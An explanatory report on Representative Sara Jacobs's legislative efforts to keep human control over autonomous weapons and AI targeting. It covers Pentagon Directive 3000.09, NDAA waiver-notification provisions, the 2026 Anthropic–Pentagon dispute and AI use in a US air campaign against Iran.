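# Sara Jacobs on autonomous weapons and human control over lethal force

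## The Pentagon's autonomy rule and Jacobs's first AI amendment (2012–2023)

Sara Jacobs is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from San Diego, California. She sits on the House Armed Services Committee, which drafts the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. She holds that people must be meaningfully involved before the military uses autonomous weapons for lethal force, and that Congress must be able to check that they are. She expressed the first requirement most clearly in a 2026 bill against intentionally lethal strikes without meaningful human oversight, which her office announced in *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

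Jacobs's position responds to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. The directive is internal policy that binds the armed services and the rest of the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not bind the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations, or police and border agencies. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, and NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that President Trump ordered a revision in 2026.

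### Who picks the target

The directive classifies weapons by who picks the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but a person can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. It still counts as autonomous because nobody has to act for it to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

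A loitering drone is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it dives on a target. If the operator watches the video feed, picks out a particular tank and sends the drone at it, the drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the tank. This is true even if the drone tracks the tank, times its dive and steers itself in. If the operator instead launches the drone with instructions to attack any tank of a certain model that it finds in a certain area, the drone is autonomous because it selects the target. An abort button would make it operator-supervised, but still autonomous.

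The 2012 text left some room for argument about that second drone, because someone could have described "all tanks of this model" as a group that the operator had selected. The 2023 text rules this out by defining a specific target group, which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original directive and later joined the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the new text, Scharre (2023) called this the most significant clarification in it.

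None of these definitions depends on artificial intelligence. Scharre gives the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile defense as examples of weapons with modes of varying autonomy, and both are decades old. Much military AI also faces no special scrutiny under the directive. A weapon whose software finds possible targets and shows them to an operator is semi-autonomous as long as the operator chooses the target. Software that is not part of a weapon system falls outside the directive.

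### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Under the directive's main standard, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The standard does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must act before the system can use force. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," as Breaking Defense reported in *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*.

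A commander can therefore exercise judgment early, by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what, and leave the individual strikes to the machine. The text suggests this, because senior officials check that the design allows for human judgment in the expected process for planning and using the weapon, and the text doesn't mention individual shots.

Human Rights Watch objected that neither version explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The objection is hard to dispute on the text, since the 2023 glossary defines "operator," "failure" and "state transition matrix" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment," the policy's central requirement. Human Rights Watch wanted a standard of meaningful human control, with bans on weapons that lack it and on autonomous weapons that target people. The Pentagon instead deleted several references to "control"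 in 2023. An unnamed official explained to civil society groups that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment.

Some of the surrounding clauses give the standard more substance. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and a geographic area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop attacking or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions off. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. But the second drone could meet all these limits and still kill a tank crew without anyone having approved that strike.

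### Senior review and its exceptions

The directive's main practical requirement is senior review, in which top Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. Before the military puts it into operational use, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

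At the first stage, the officials verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second, they look for evidence from realistic tests, adequate training and a completed legal review. If the officials do not approve the weapon, the Pentagon may not develop or field it.

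Four kinds of weapon skip this process and go through ordinary procurement channels:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at equipment such as missiles and aircraft;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
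- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The first drone is exempt under the first item. The second drone needs both approvals, and adding an abort button would not exempt it, because it searches for targets rather than defending something. No exemption covers a lethal autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, but the directive permits such a weapon if the reviewers approve it. Human Rights Watch regarded that permission as one of the directive's main failings.

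In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the review requirements at the request of the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or any one of the three under secretaries. Under the 2012 version, two under secretaries and the chairman had to make the request together. The 2023 version replaced "and" with "or," so that, as Scharre noted, the officials no longer all need to agree. The 2012 version also did not allow legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, although another paragraph still requires the heads of the armed services to ensure that legal reviews take place.

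A waiver removes the two approvals and the checks that go with them. The human judgment standard, the testing rules and the duty to follow the law of war still apply because they are in other parts of the directive, but none of those senior officials has to confirm that the weapon meets them. The waiver clause does not require notice to Congress, a gap that a later law addresses.

It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used these procedures. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo senior review, and a Congressional Research Service report from the same year that identified none. Asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. Vincent (2023), in *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps*, reports that by the end of that year the department had still not confirmed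 whether any system had gone through review since the policy was reissued.

The United States may have built nothing that needed review, which was roughly the Congressional Research Service's explanation. Alternatively, some weapons may have gone ahead without anyone asking whether they needed review. That possibility is worth taking seriously because, according to Scharre, the procurement process under the 2012 directive had no step requiring a program to establish whether review applied. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

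### The January 2023 reissue

Horowitz called the reissue "not a major policy change," which is accurate for the core of the directive, since the definition of an autonomous weapon, the human judgment standard and the two-stage review all carried over. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributed the update to changes in the department and the world, and to a requirement to renew directives periodically.

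Much of the new text is administrative. It created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the policy, procurement, research, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff. The group advises the armed services on whether a weapon needs review and gathers information for the senior officials, but it has no vote. The reissue also assigned duties to offices that did not exist in 2012, including the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which was set up in 2022 and now monitors AI in these weapons.

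Weapons that use AI must also now follow the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles. One of the five principles requires the department to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The reissue tightened some requirements and loosened others. It added the geographic limit on attacks and the check on risks to non-targets. It also required a new review when changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets take it outside the earlier approval. Procurement guidance must now make programs document any finding that a weapon is exempt, a step missing from the 2012 system.

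Other parts of the rules became looser. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, but now it must "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The exemption for defensive weapons was based on the assumption that people at the site could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Scharre notes that the new version drops this condition and extends the exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, without limiting it to sudden or massed attacks.

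Jacobs appears to have made no public comment on the reissue, so her view of it has to be inferred from later legislation. The 2026 bill would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, which suggests that she objects less to the wording than to the Pentagon's ability to waive or rewrite the policy by itself. This inference is tentative, because the bill has two other sponsors and came more than three years after the reissue.

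### Jacobs's amendment on failing AI

Five months after the reissue, Jacobs offered an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal year 2024. The amendment was part of the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023), a package of several dozen amendments for members to take up together. The committee approved the package in June 2023.

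The amendment required the secretary of defense, through the chief digital and AI officer, to set up a process for assessing whether AI technology the Pentagon uses is "functioning responsibly," and for reporting and fixing any that is not. If the fixes failed, the Pentagon would stop using the technology until a fix worked. For example, target-recognition software might keep mistaking tractors for tanks. The directive's reviewers might have approved the weapon years earlier, or never have seen it because an operator makes the final choice. Jacobs's process would require the Pentagon to correct the software or stop using it.

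The amendment covered all AI that the Pentagon uses, not only weapons, so its scope was much broader than the directive's. Unlike the directive, however, it had no provisions specifically on autonomous weapons, lethal force or the human role in a strike. It also left the meaning of "responsibly" to the Pentagon, which had to write clear criteria, take its own earlier criteria into account and inform the developers and troops who work with the technology.

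DefenseScoop reported in *House lawmakers want DOD to create a process for reporting and retiring irresponsible AI* that the amendment was also meant to give service members a formal way to report AI errors and biases, including in combat. The amendment's text is weaker, because it requires the Pentagon to report technology it has already found to be failing and to tell troops about the process, but does not create a channel for soldiers to report problems themselves. Jacobs returned to the problem in 2026, proposing an AI incident and vulnerability reporting program, which her office announced in *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures at Pentagon* (2026).

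The provision was section 220 of the House bill, according to the U.S. Congress text. The final law of December 22, 2023 has no section of that name, but its section 1544(b) contains the same three steps in almost the same words. The legal database AGORA reproduces that section in *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023).

| | Jacobs's amendment | Section 1544(b) and its deadlines |
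|---|---|---|
| Test | Is the AI "functioning responsibly"? | Does the AI comply with a testing framework based on responsible-AI principles? |
| Who sets the test | The secretary of defense writes the criteria | The chief digital and AI officer selects the framework; the secretary writes criteria for compliance |
| If the AI fails | Report it, fix it, stop using it if fixes fail | The same |
| Deadline | Start within 120 days, finish within one year | Finish within 120 days |
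| Account to Congress | Briefing within 160 days that explains the criteria; report within one year | Briefing within 150 days |

Jacobs's office claimed credit for the result in *Rep. Sara Jacobs Brings Home Big Wins for San Diego’s Military Community* (2023), which listed a process for "correcting or retiring AI deemed not responsible" among the provisions she had secured. Together with the close match in wording, this makes it fairly certain that the provision in the law came from her amendment.

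The changes had both benefits and drawbacks for her. A testing framework is easier to apply than a word like "responsibly" on its own, and the Pentagon had until April 20, 2024 to finish everything. But the chief digital and AI officer chooses the framework, and Congress lost both the one-year report and the explicit right to an explanation of the criteria.

Another clause of section 1544, closer to the question of human control, requires the Pentagon to clarify its guidance on human intervention and oversight when algorithms generate offensive or lethal courses of action. Jacobs's amendment has no similar clause.

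The only provision of the 2024 law that addresses changes to Directive 3000.09 by name came from Andy Kim, then a Democratic House member from New Jersey, not Jacobs. Kim's amendment was in the same package as hers and became section 251. AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) reproduces the text. Within 30 days of changing the directive, the secretary of defense must brief the congressional defense committees on what changed and why. Congress thus hears about a new rule after it has taken effect. Section 251 covers only changes to the directive itself, so waiving the directive's requirements for a particular weapon would not trigger a briefing.

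## Notifying Congress of waivers (2024–2025)

After the January 2023 reissue, the Pentagon would not say which weapons had gone through senior review. In August 2023, an unnamed Pentagon autonomy specialist told DefenseScoop that work under the new version had started but that the details were classified. In September, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system," according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

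This was a change from 2019, when a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed review. It also came just as Hicks launched Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Hicks said that Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, but outsiders had no way to check. Kim's section 251, enacted that December, did not give them one.

### The annual report

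Congress responded with section 1066 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, which AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* reproduces. By December 31, 2025, and every year after that until the end of 2029, the secretary of defense must report to the congressional defense committees, meaning the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that:

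- senior officials have approved under the directive, with dates;
- have received a waiver of senior review, with dates;
- are still under review;
- failed to win approval.

Section 1066 calls this a report on "approval and deployment," but none of the four required lists has to include deployment locations. The first report covers whatever earlier period the secretary considers relevant, and later ones cover the time since the previous report. The reports must be unclassified, but the Pentagon may add a classified annex. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* contrasted the new requirement with the Pentagon's reticence about its reviews.

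It is unclear who proposed section 1066. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* explains that the leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final bill without a formal conference committee. Neither the enacted text nor DefenseScoop's article names a sponsor, so there is no good basis for crediting the section to Jacobs. The Washington Times (2024) reported that month that a bipartisan House task force on AI had recommended "robust oversight" of autonomous weapons policy and wanted the House Armed Services Committee to take the lead in holding hearings.

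An annual list is a poor way for Congress to learn of waivers. If the deputy secretary waives review in January, Congress may not hear of it until the end of December, and even then it is entitled only to the weapon's name and a date, not an explanation.

### From Jacobs's amendment to section 1061

Jacobs's next amendment dealt with both problems. The House Armed Services Committee took up the defense bill for fiscal year 2026 on July 15, 2025, and adopted the amendment by voice vote as part of a larger package. The committee's table of amendments, *H.R. 3838* (2025), lists it as log 5252, with Jacobs as its only sponsor.

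The text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Chairman's Mark En Bloc #2* (2025), requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of issuing any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a successor directive. The notice must give the rationale for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and say how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

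President Trump signed the final bill on December 18, 2025, according to Congressional Research Service (2026). Jacobs's amendment had become section 1061, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* shows that its deadline and three required elements had survived intact. Congress made three changes:

- **Place in the law.** The amendment would have been a freestanding section of the annual act. The final version adds a new section, 130g, to title 10 of the US Code, the permanent collection of laws on the armed forces. Both forms are binding, but a rule in title 10 is easier to find and harder to forget.
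- **Secrecy.** The amendment allowed a classified annex "as necessary." The law allows one "as the Secretary determines necessary," which makes explicit who decides.
- **Legal reviews.** The law also amends section 1066, so that the annual lists must include weapons for which the Pentagon has waived a legal review, weapons still undergoing one and weapons that failed one.

The addition on legal reviews is the most substantial of the three. The Pentagon must now disclose any waiver of legal review, though Congress did not restore the 2012 ban on such waivers. Jacobs's amendment did not address this, and it is unclear who added the requirement.

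The duty to notify Congress of waivers has no end date, unlike the annual reporting requirement. It is also broader, since section 130g covers any waiver under the directive, while section 1066, which requires the annual reports, covers only "lethal" autonomous weapons and does not define "lethal."

Jacobs nevertheless voted against the committee's bill. The vote was 55–2, and MeriTalk reported that the only other opponent was Ro Khanna, also a California Democrat. In her office's statement, *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against NDAA Due to Lack of Constraints* (2025), she gave reasons unrelated to AI. She objected to the use of troops in Los Angeles and to the committee's failure to tighten the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use the military against unrest inside the country, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops to enforce civilian law. In the same statement,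 she said she was proud of having secured "transparency and accountability" in the Pentagon's use of AI.

### A waiver, day by day

To see what the law does, suppose the Army has a prototype of the tank-hunting drone described earlier, the version that selects its own targets. A crisis breaks out before senior officials have reviewed the drone. An under secretary asks for a waiver, and the deputy secretary grants it.

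| Date | Event | What the Pentagon must tell the committees |
|---|---|---|
| January 5, 2026 | The deputy secretary waives senior review, expecting to need the waiver for six months | Nothing yet |
| January 12 | The drones reach a unit overseas | Nothing yet |
| January 20 | A drone destroys a tank and kills its crew | Nothing yet |
| February 4 | The 30-day deadline arrives | The reason for the waiver, a description of the drone and the six-month estimate |
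| July 5 | The six months run out | Nothing, unless the Pentagon issues a new waiver |
| December 31 | The annual report is due | The drone's name and the date of the waiver |

Without Jacobs's provision, the committees might not have learned of the waiver until the date in the last row. With it, they learn of the waiver almost 11 months earlier and are given a reason for it, but the drone has already killed people by then. The notice does not have to mention the strike, the number of drones or how well they performed in tests. The six-month duration is only an estimate, so the Pentagon does not have to stop using the drones when it ends.

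The committees can respond by demanding a briefing or holding a hearing, but they cannot cancel the waiver. Congress would have to pass a law or cut off funding to do that, and the president could veto either.

### Is notice after the fact enough?

The best argument for Jacobs's approach is that waivers are meant for emergencies. If troops under attack need a weapon this week, requiring permission from Congress first could lead to deaths. A 30-day deadline for notifying Congress does not slow the military down. It may also discourage weak requests, because officials know they must justify each waiver in writing to the committees that oversee their budget. That effect is plausible, but there is no public evidence of it yet.

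There was also a political case for requiring only notice, since an amendment that let Congress block waivers would probably have failed. The same table of amendments shows that the committee rejected at least four other Jacobs amendments that day, each by 27 votes to 30. One would have required human rights offices at the military's regional commands, and another would have barred the defense secretary from discussing classified material on personal devices. The waiver amendment passed without a recorded vote.

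However, notice is a weak check on lethal force, partly because it comes late. Section 130g also doesn't require the Pentagon or the committees to publish the notices, even though they are unclassified. The important facts seem likely to be in the classified annex, since the Pentagon specialist quoted in 2023 regarded even the progress of reviews as classified. If so, members can read those facts but cannot discuss them openly.

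A more serious gap is that the law depends on officials deciding that they need a waiver. Suppose an operator selects a formation of tanks and launches a drone at it. The formation scatters among other vehicles, and the drone's software identifies the original tanks. Officials could reasonably call this drone semi-autonomous because a person selected the group, but they could be wrong if the software is choosing the targets in practice. Either way, a weapon they classify as semi-autonomous needs no review and therefore no waiver, so Congress gets no notice. The drone would not appear in the annual report either, because none of the four lists covers weapons that officials have found to be exempt.

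The Pentagon could also reduce the number of waivers by rewriting the directive. Section 130g would still apply under a new name or number because it covers "any successor directive." But if a new version exempted more weapons from review, there would be fewer requirements to waive. Congress would then have to rely on the section 251 briefing, which comes after the change.

### "Authorize each use of force"

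Jacobs also proposed report language for the 2025 bill requesting a briefing on the human role in a strike, and the committee adopted it, again by voice vote. Report language is not legally binding, but the Pentagon has good reason not to ignore the committee that writes its annual policy bill.

Jacobs's office and the committee's table describe her request differently. According to her office, the under secretary for policy must explain in a briefing how the Pentagon ensures that people "authorize each use of force" with both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The briefing must also cover gaps in current policy and what the department is doing to preserve human oversight. The committee's table has a looser version, in which humans "remain responsible for decisions to use force."

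Suppose a commander launches ten of the tank-hunting drones into an area and they destroy ten tanks. This satisfies the committee's version, because the commander is responsible for the decision to launch them. The office's version, read naturally, would require a person to approve each of the ten strikes, which would mean a human in the loop. A Pentagon lawyer might reply that the launch was a single use of force, which the commander authorized, and the office's wording does not rule out that reading.

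The directive is closer to the committee's version, because the commander's choice of area, time and type of tank could be enough human judgment to satisfy it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term," whose meaning can vary between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

If the office's wording is accurate, Jacobs asked the Pentagon how it ensures something its own policy does not require. To brief her honestly, officials would have to start by acknowledging that. But she was only requesting information, and the request is not evidence that she was already proposing a legal requirement for approval of every strike.

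Jacobs's office described a second piece of report language as a study of how AI models influence national security policy decisions, including the risk of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The study would also examine how the Pentagon oversees waivers of its main AI policies. It would cover systems that the directive largely does not address, such as software that recommends a course of action to a general but does not fire weapons.

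The text printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2025) is different. The item has the expected title, "Preferences and Tendencies of Artificial Intelligence Models in National Security Decision-making," but its body asks for a report by March 1, 2026 on AI tools in "routine, non-lethal workflows," with examples of successful uses and recommendations for expanding them. The body appears to duplicate another Jacobs request in the same package, about AI in daily office work, so the mismatch was probably a clerical error. If the error survived into the committee's final report, the Pentagon could comply without addressing automation bias.

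### What has followed

The first annual report under section 1066 was due on December 31, 2025, 13 days after Congress's additions on legal reviews became law. The *Defense Primer*, updated in late March 2026, describes both the annual reports and the waiver notices but does not mention the Pentagon submitting any. It also notes that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them.

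The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, since it could have sent the committees a report without releasing it. An absence of waiver notices would not prove much either, because the Pentagon may have issued no waivers. In June 2026, Representative Omar's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* proposed adding to the annual reports an assessment of how the Pentagon reviews these weapons. Its stated aim was to improve oversight of "human command responsibility."

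## The Anthropic dispute, the Iran war and the House defense bill (2026)

In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to hold the Pentagon to a stricter limit on autonomous weapons than the Pentagon's own policy sets. The department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. It later asked the companies to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to such weapons in principle and said they might prove critical to national defense. But he said that for now, "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous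 weapons."

Directive 3000.09 permits such weapons if senior officials approve them, so Anthropic's terms would have ruled out something that Pentagon policy allows. There was no public sign that the Pentagon had put Claude into an autonomous weapon. The two sides were arguing about future uses and who could rule them out.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm on Friday, February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms or be declared a "supply chain risk," according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). Anthropic did not accept. That Friday, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from doing business with the company and gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch suppliers. Amodei confirmed on March 5 that Anthropic had received the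 formal letter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

### The Pentagon's case and Jacobs's questions

Hegseth's main argument was about democratic authority. In his announcement, which appears in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, he wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." This argument has some force because elected officials answer to voters for how the military fights, and a commander can't easily plan around a supplier that may object to a lawful mission.

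He also told Congress that the company's restrictions created a national security risk and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available," according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. The second claim is harder to accept, since the Pentagon could have ended the contract.

Jacobs raised this point on March 5, when Under Secretary Michael Duffy, the Pentagon's head of procurement, appeared before the House Armed Services Committee. Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on Anthropic blacklist and AI procurement rules* (2026) summarizes the exchange. The summary is AI-generated and carries a warning about possible mistakes, so it is more reliable for the subjects discussed than for the exact words.

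According to the summary, Jacobs argued that Congress had created the designation for companies tied to foreign adversaries, such as Huawei, not for American firms. She asked whether the department had considered narrower steps, including canceling the contract. She also noted that OpenAI had won a classified Pentagon deal with similar restrictions, and said that treating two companies differently over the same terms was retaliation.

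Duffy defended the decision, saying that AI services need constant updates from their makers, which creates vulnerabilities and means the Pentagon must be able to trust its suppliers. He added that other vendors had offered their services without Anthropic's limits, and he promised the committee more information.

The point about updates is good because a company that can change its product after delivery has more leverage than one that sells trucks. But it applies to every AI supplier, including OpenAI, so it does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. A better answer might have been that canceling one contract would leave Claude inside other contractors' products. The summary does not record Duffy making that argument.

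Jacobs's questions, as summarized, were about the abuse of a procurement power. They do not show that she wanted Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons to become national policy.

Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the public fight "sophomoric," according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails against the unethical use*. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, asked how Claude could be a security risk while US troops were using it in combat against Iran, according to his office.

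Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on March 9. A district court in California granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, but on April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for a stay. In the Congressional Research Service's view, that denial undid the injunction. According to the Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026), the company lost its contract, and the legal battle was still going on in November.

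### What AI did in the Iran war

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth's announcement. Its commanders acknowledged using AI. According to The Independent's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools could do in seconds what once took hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Hegseth later told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions," ABC 17 News reported.

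The best-known tool is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. In Iran, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications to show where enemy forces were, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in the spring that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*.

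That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes, which shows how much checking the military had to do. Many teams work in parallel, so each check could have taken longer than four minutes.

Claude's part is less certain. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used the model to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. A source familiar with the Pentagon's use of Claude told The Independent that it helps staff get through large volumes of intelligence but does not choose what to strike. Both accounts could be true, since software can identify possible targets for a person to choose from.

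The public evidence supports the claim that AI helped find and rank targets, and none of it contradicts officials who say people approved the strikes. How carefully those people checked the software's output is unknown. Even the leaders of Jacobs's committee did not clearly understand how the military was using AI in Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

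### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian officials said about 175 people died, most of them children, while other counts start at 168. The New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. According to the Times's account, as relayed by Common Dreams, US forces were attacking a military base next door, and the school building had once been part of that base. NOTUS also attributes the mistake to reportedly outdated data.

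Nobody has established that AI caused the strike. The Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group that campaigns against AI weapons, cites early reporting that overreliance on AI may be partly to blame, but it notes that the official investigation was still open in November.

A planner working from the same outdated record might have made the same mistake without any AI. AI could also have made the mistake more likely by quickly passing the old label to someone who assumed the system had checked it. To determine whether AI contributed, investigators would need to know what software, if any, proposed the target, what its operator saw, and whether anyone compared the record with recent images.

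Jacobs's office says she secured a provision in the House defense bill requiring the Pentagon to share its Minab investigation with Congress and publish an unclassified version. Her office does not blame AI in its description of the provision.

### Over-trust and the human in the loop

Jacobs was more direct about AI targeting in general. She told NBC News in March that AI tools sometimes fail in hard-to-spot ways, but that operators "continue to over-trust them," as quoted in the Libertarian Institute's *Department of War Using Palantir AI to Pick Targets in Iran*. She wanted strict guardrails to guarantee that "a human is in the loop in every decision to use lethal force."

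This goes well beyond the directive, but like her 2025 request for a briefing, it leaves open whether a commander who launches ten drones at ten tanks makes one decision or ten.

Her remark about over-trust matters more for software such as Maven, because a human in the loop may not be much protection if that person trusts the software too much. Suppose an analyst reviews 50 proposed targets in a shift, and each check takes time away from the next. The first 49 are sound. The fiftieth is a former barracks that is now a clinic, and the analyst approves it after only a glance, so the software's mistake goes through even though a person made the final decision.

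This is automation bias, and time pressure makes it worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the combination turns human supervision into "rubber-stamping." The group advocates tighter AI rules, but the mechanism it describes is plausible, and the pace of the Iran campaign makes it more worrying.

Jacobs took up the problem at the hearing where Stanley testified. She is not on that subcommittee but joined it for the day. She pointed out that the directive covers weapon systems, while Maven identifies and classifies possible targets earlier in the process. That can affect who is killed even when a person makes the final decision. She asked why there was no "3000.09 or equivalent" for AI in operational decisions.

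Stanley replied that the Pentagon already had robust rules on lethal force, that they predated AI, and that commanders were responsible for following them. He said the department views AI "as any other technology," and he referred questions about particular policies to the policy office.

He was right that responsibility does not disappear when software gives advice, since commanders remain legally responsible for minimizing civilian casualties (CNN, 2026). But Jacobs had identified a different problem. A commander who is fully responsible for a strike may still have no good way of knowing that the recommendation behind it was wrong.

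### From weapons to targeting software

The House defense bill for fiscal year 2027, H.R. 8800, would begin to fill that gap. Section 1513 would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09. The new policies would have to cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and AI-enabled systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* names software for planning operations, developing targets, matching weapons to targets and recommending attacks. Maven appears to fit this description.

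In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change." He said conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another, but it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its answer.

The subcommittee on cyber and innovation wrote this extension into its draft before Jacobs offered her amendments. The House Armed Services Committee printed four of them in a package for the June markup:

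| Section | What the subcommittee had written | What Jacobs added |
|---|---|---|
| 1513, accountability | Requirements for approval, override mechanisms, traceability and accountability | Log 6595: procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating the use of force |
| 1513, training | Testing and training that match the risks of the mission | Log 6600: "training to promote calibrated reliance" on AI-enabled systems |
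| 1501, incidents | A program to report, track and fix AI failures | Log 6657: attention to "risks or failure modes arising from human-machine teaming" |
| 1512, deployment | A process for putting new AI models on shared Pentagon platforms, with a goal of 30 days after public release | Log 6663: common definitions or categories for those AI systems, including agentic ones, which can carry out tasks by themselves |

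Log 6595 is closest to her position on lethal force. Naming a person gives that person a reason to check before a strike. After a strike like the one in Minab, investigators could start by questioning the officer who authorized it instead of having to work out who that was.

The amendment would require much less than the human in the loop that Jacobs called for in March. It would only "preserve existing human command responsibility." No one would have to approve each strike, and the Pentagon might comply by naming one commander for a whole campaign.

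A named operator could also become a scapegoat for the errors of software that nobody had taught them to question. Log 6600 addresses this risk. "Calibrated reliance" means matching trust in a system to how well it performs in a given situation. An operator who rejected every recommendation would also be badly calibrated, and might make more mistakes than they would with the software.

It is uncertain whether training can achieve this in wartime. The amendment sets no standard for success. A serious test would put false recommendations into an exercise run at the speed of a real campaign and count how many the operators caught. Training is unlikely to help much if operators have no time to check recommendations, or if the software can't show them the supporting evidence.

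Log 6663 is less dramatic but useful, because two offices may test the same program differently if one calls it a planning aid and the other calls it an agent. The 30-day goal makes this more pressing, since officials would have little time to argue over labels.

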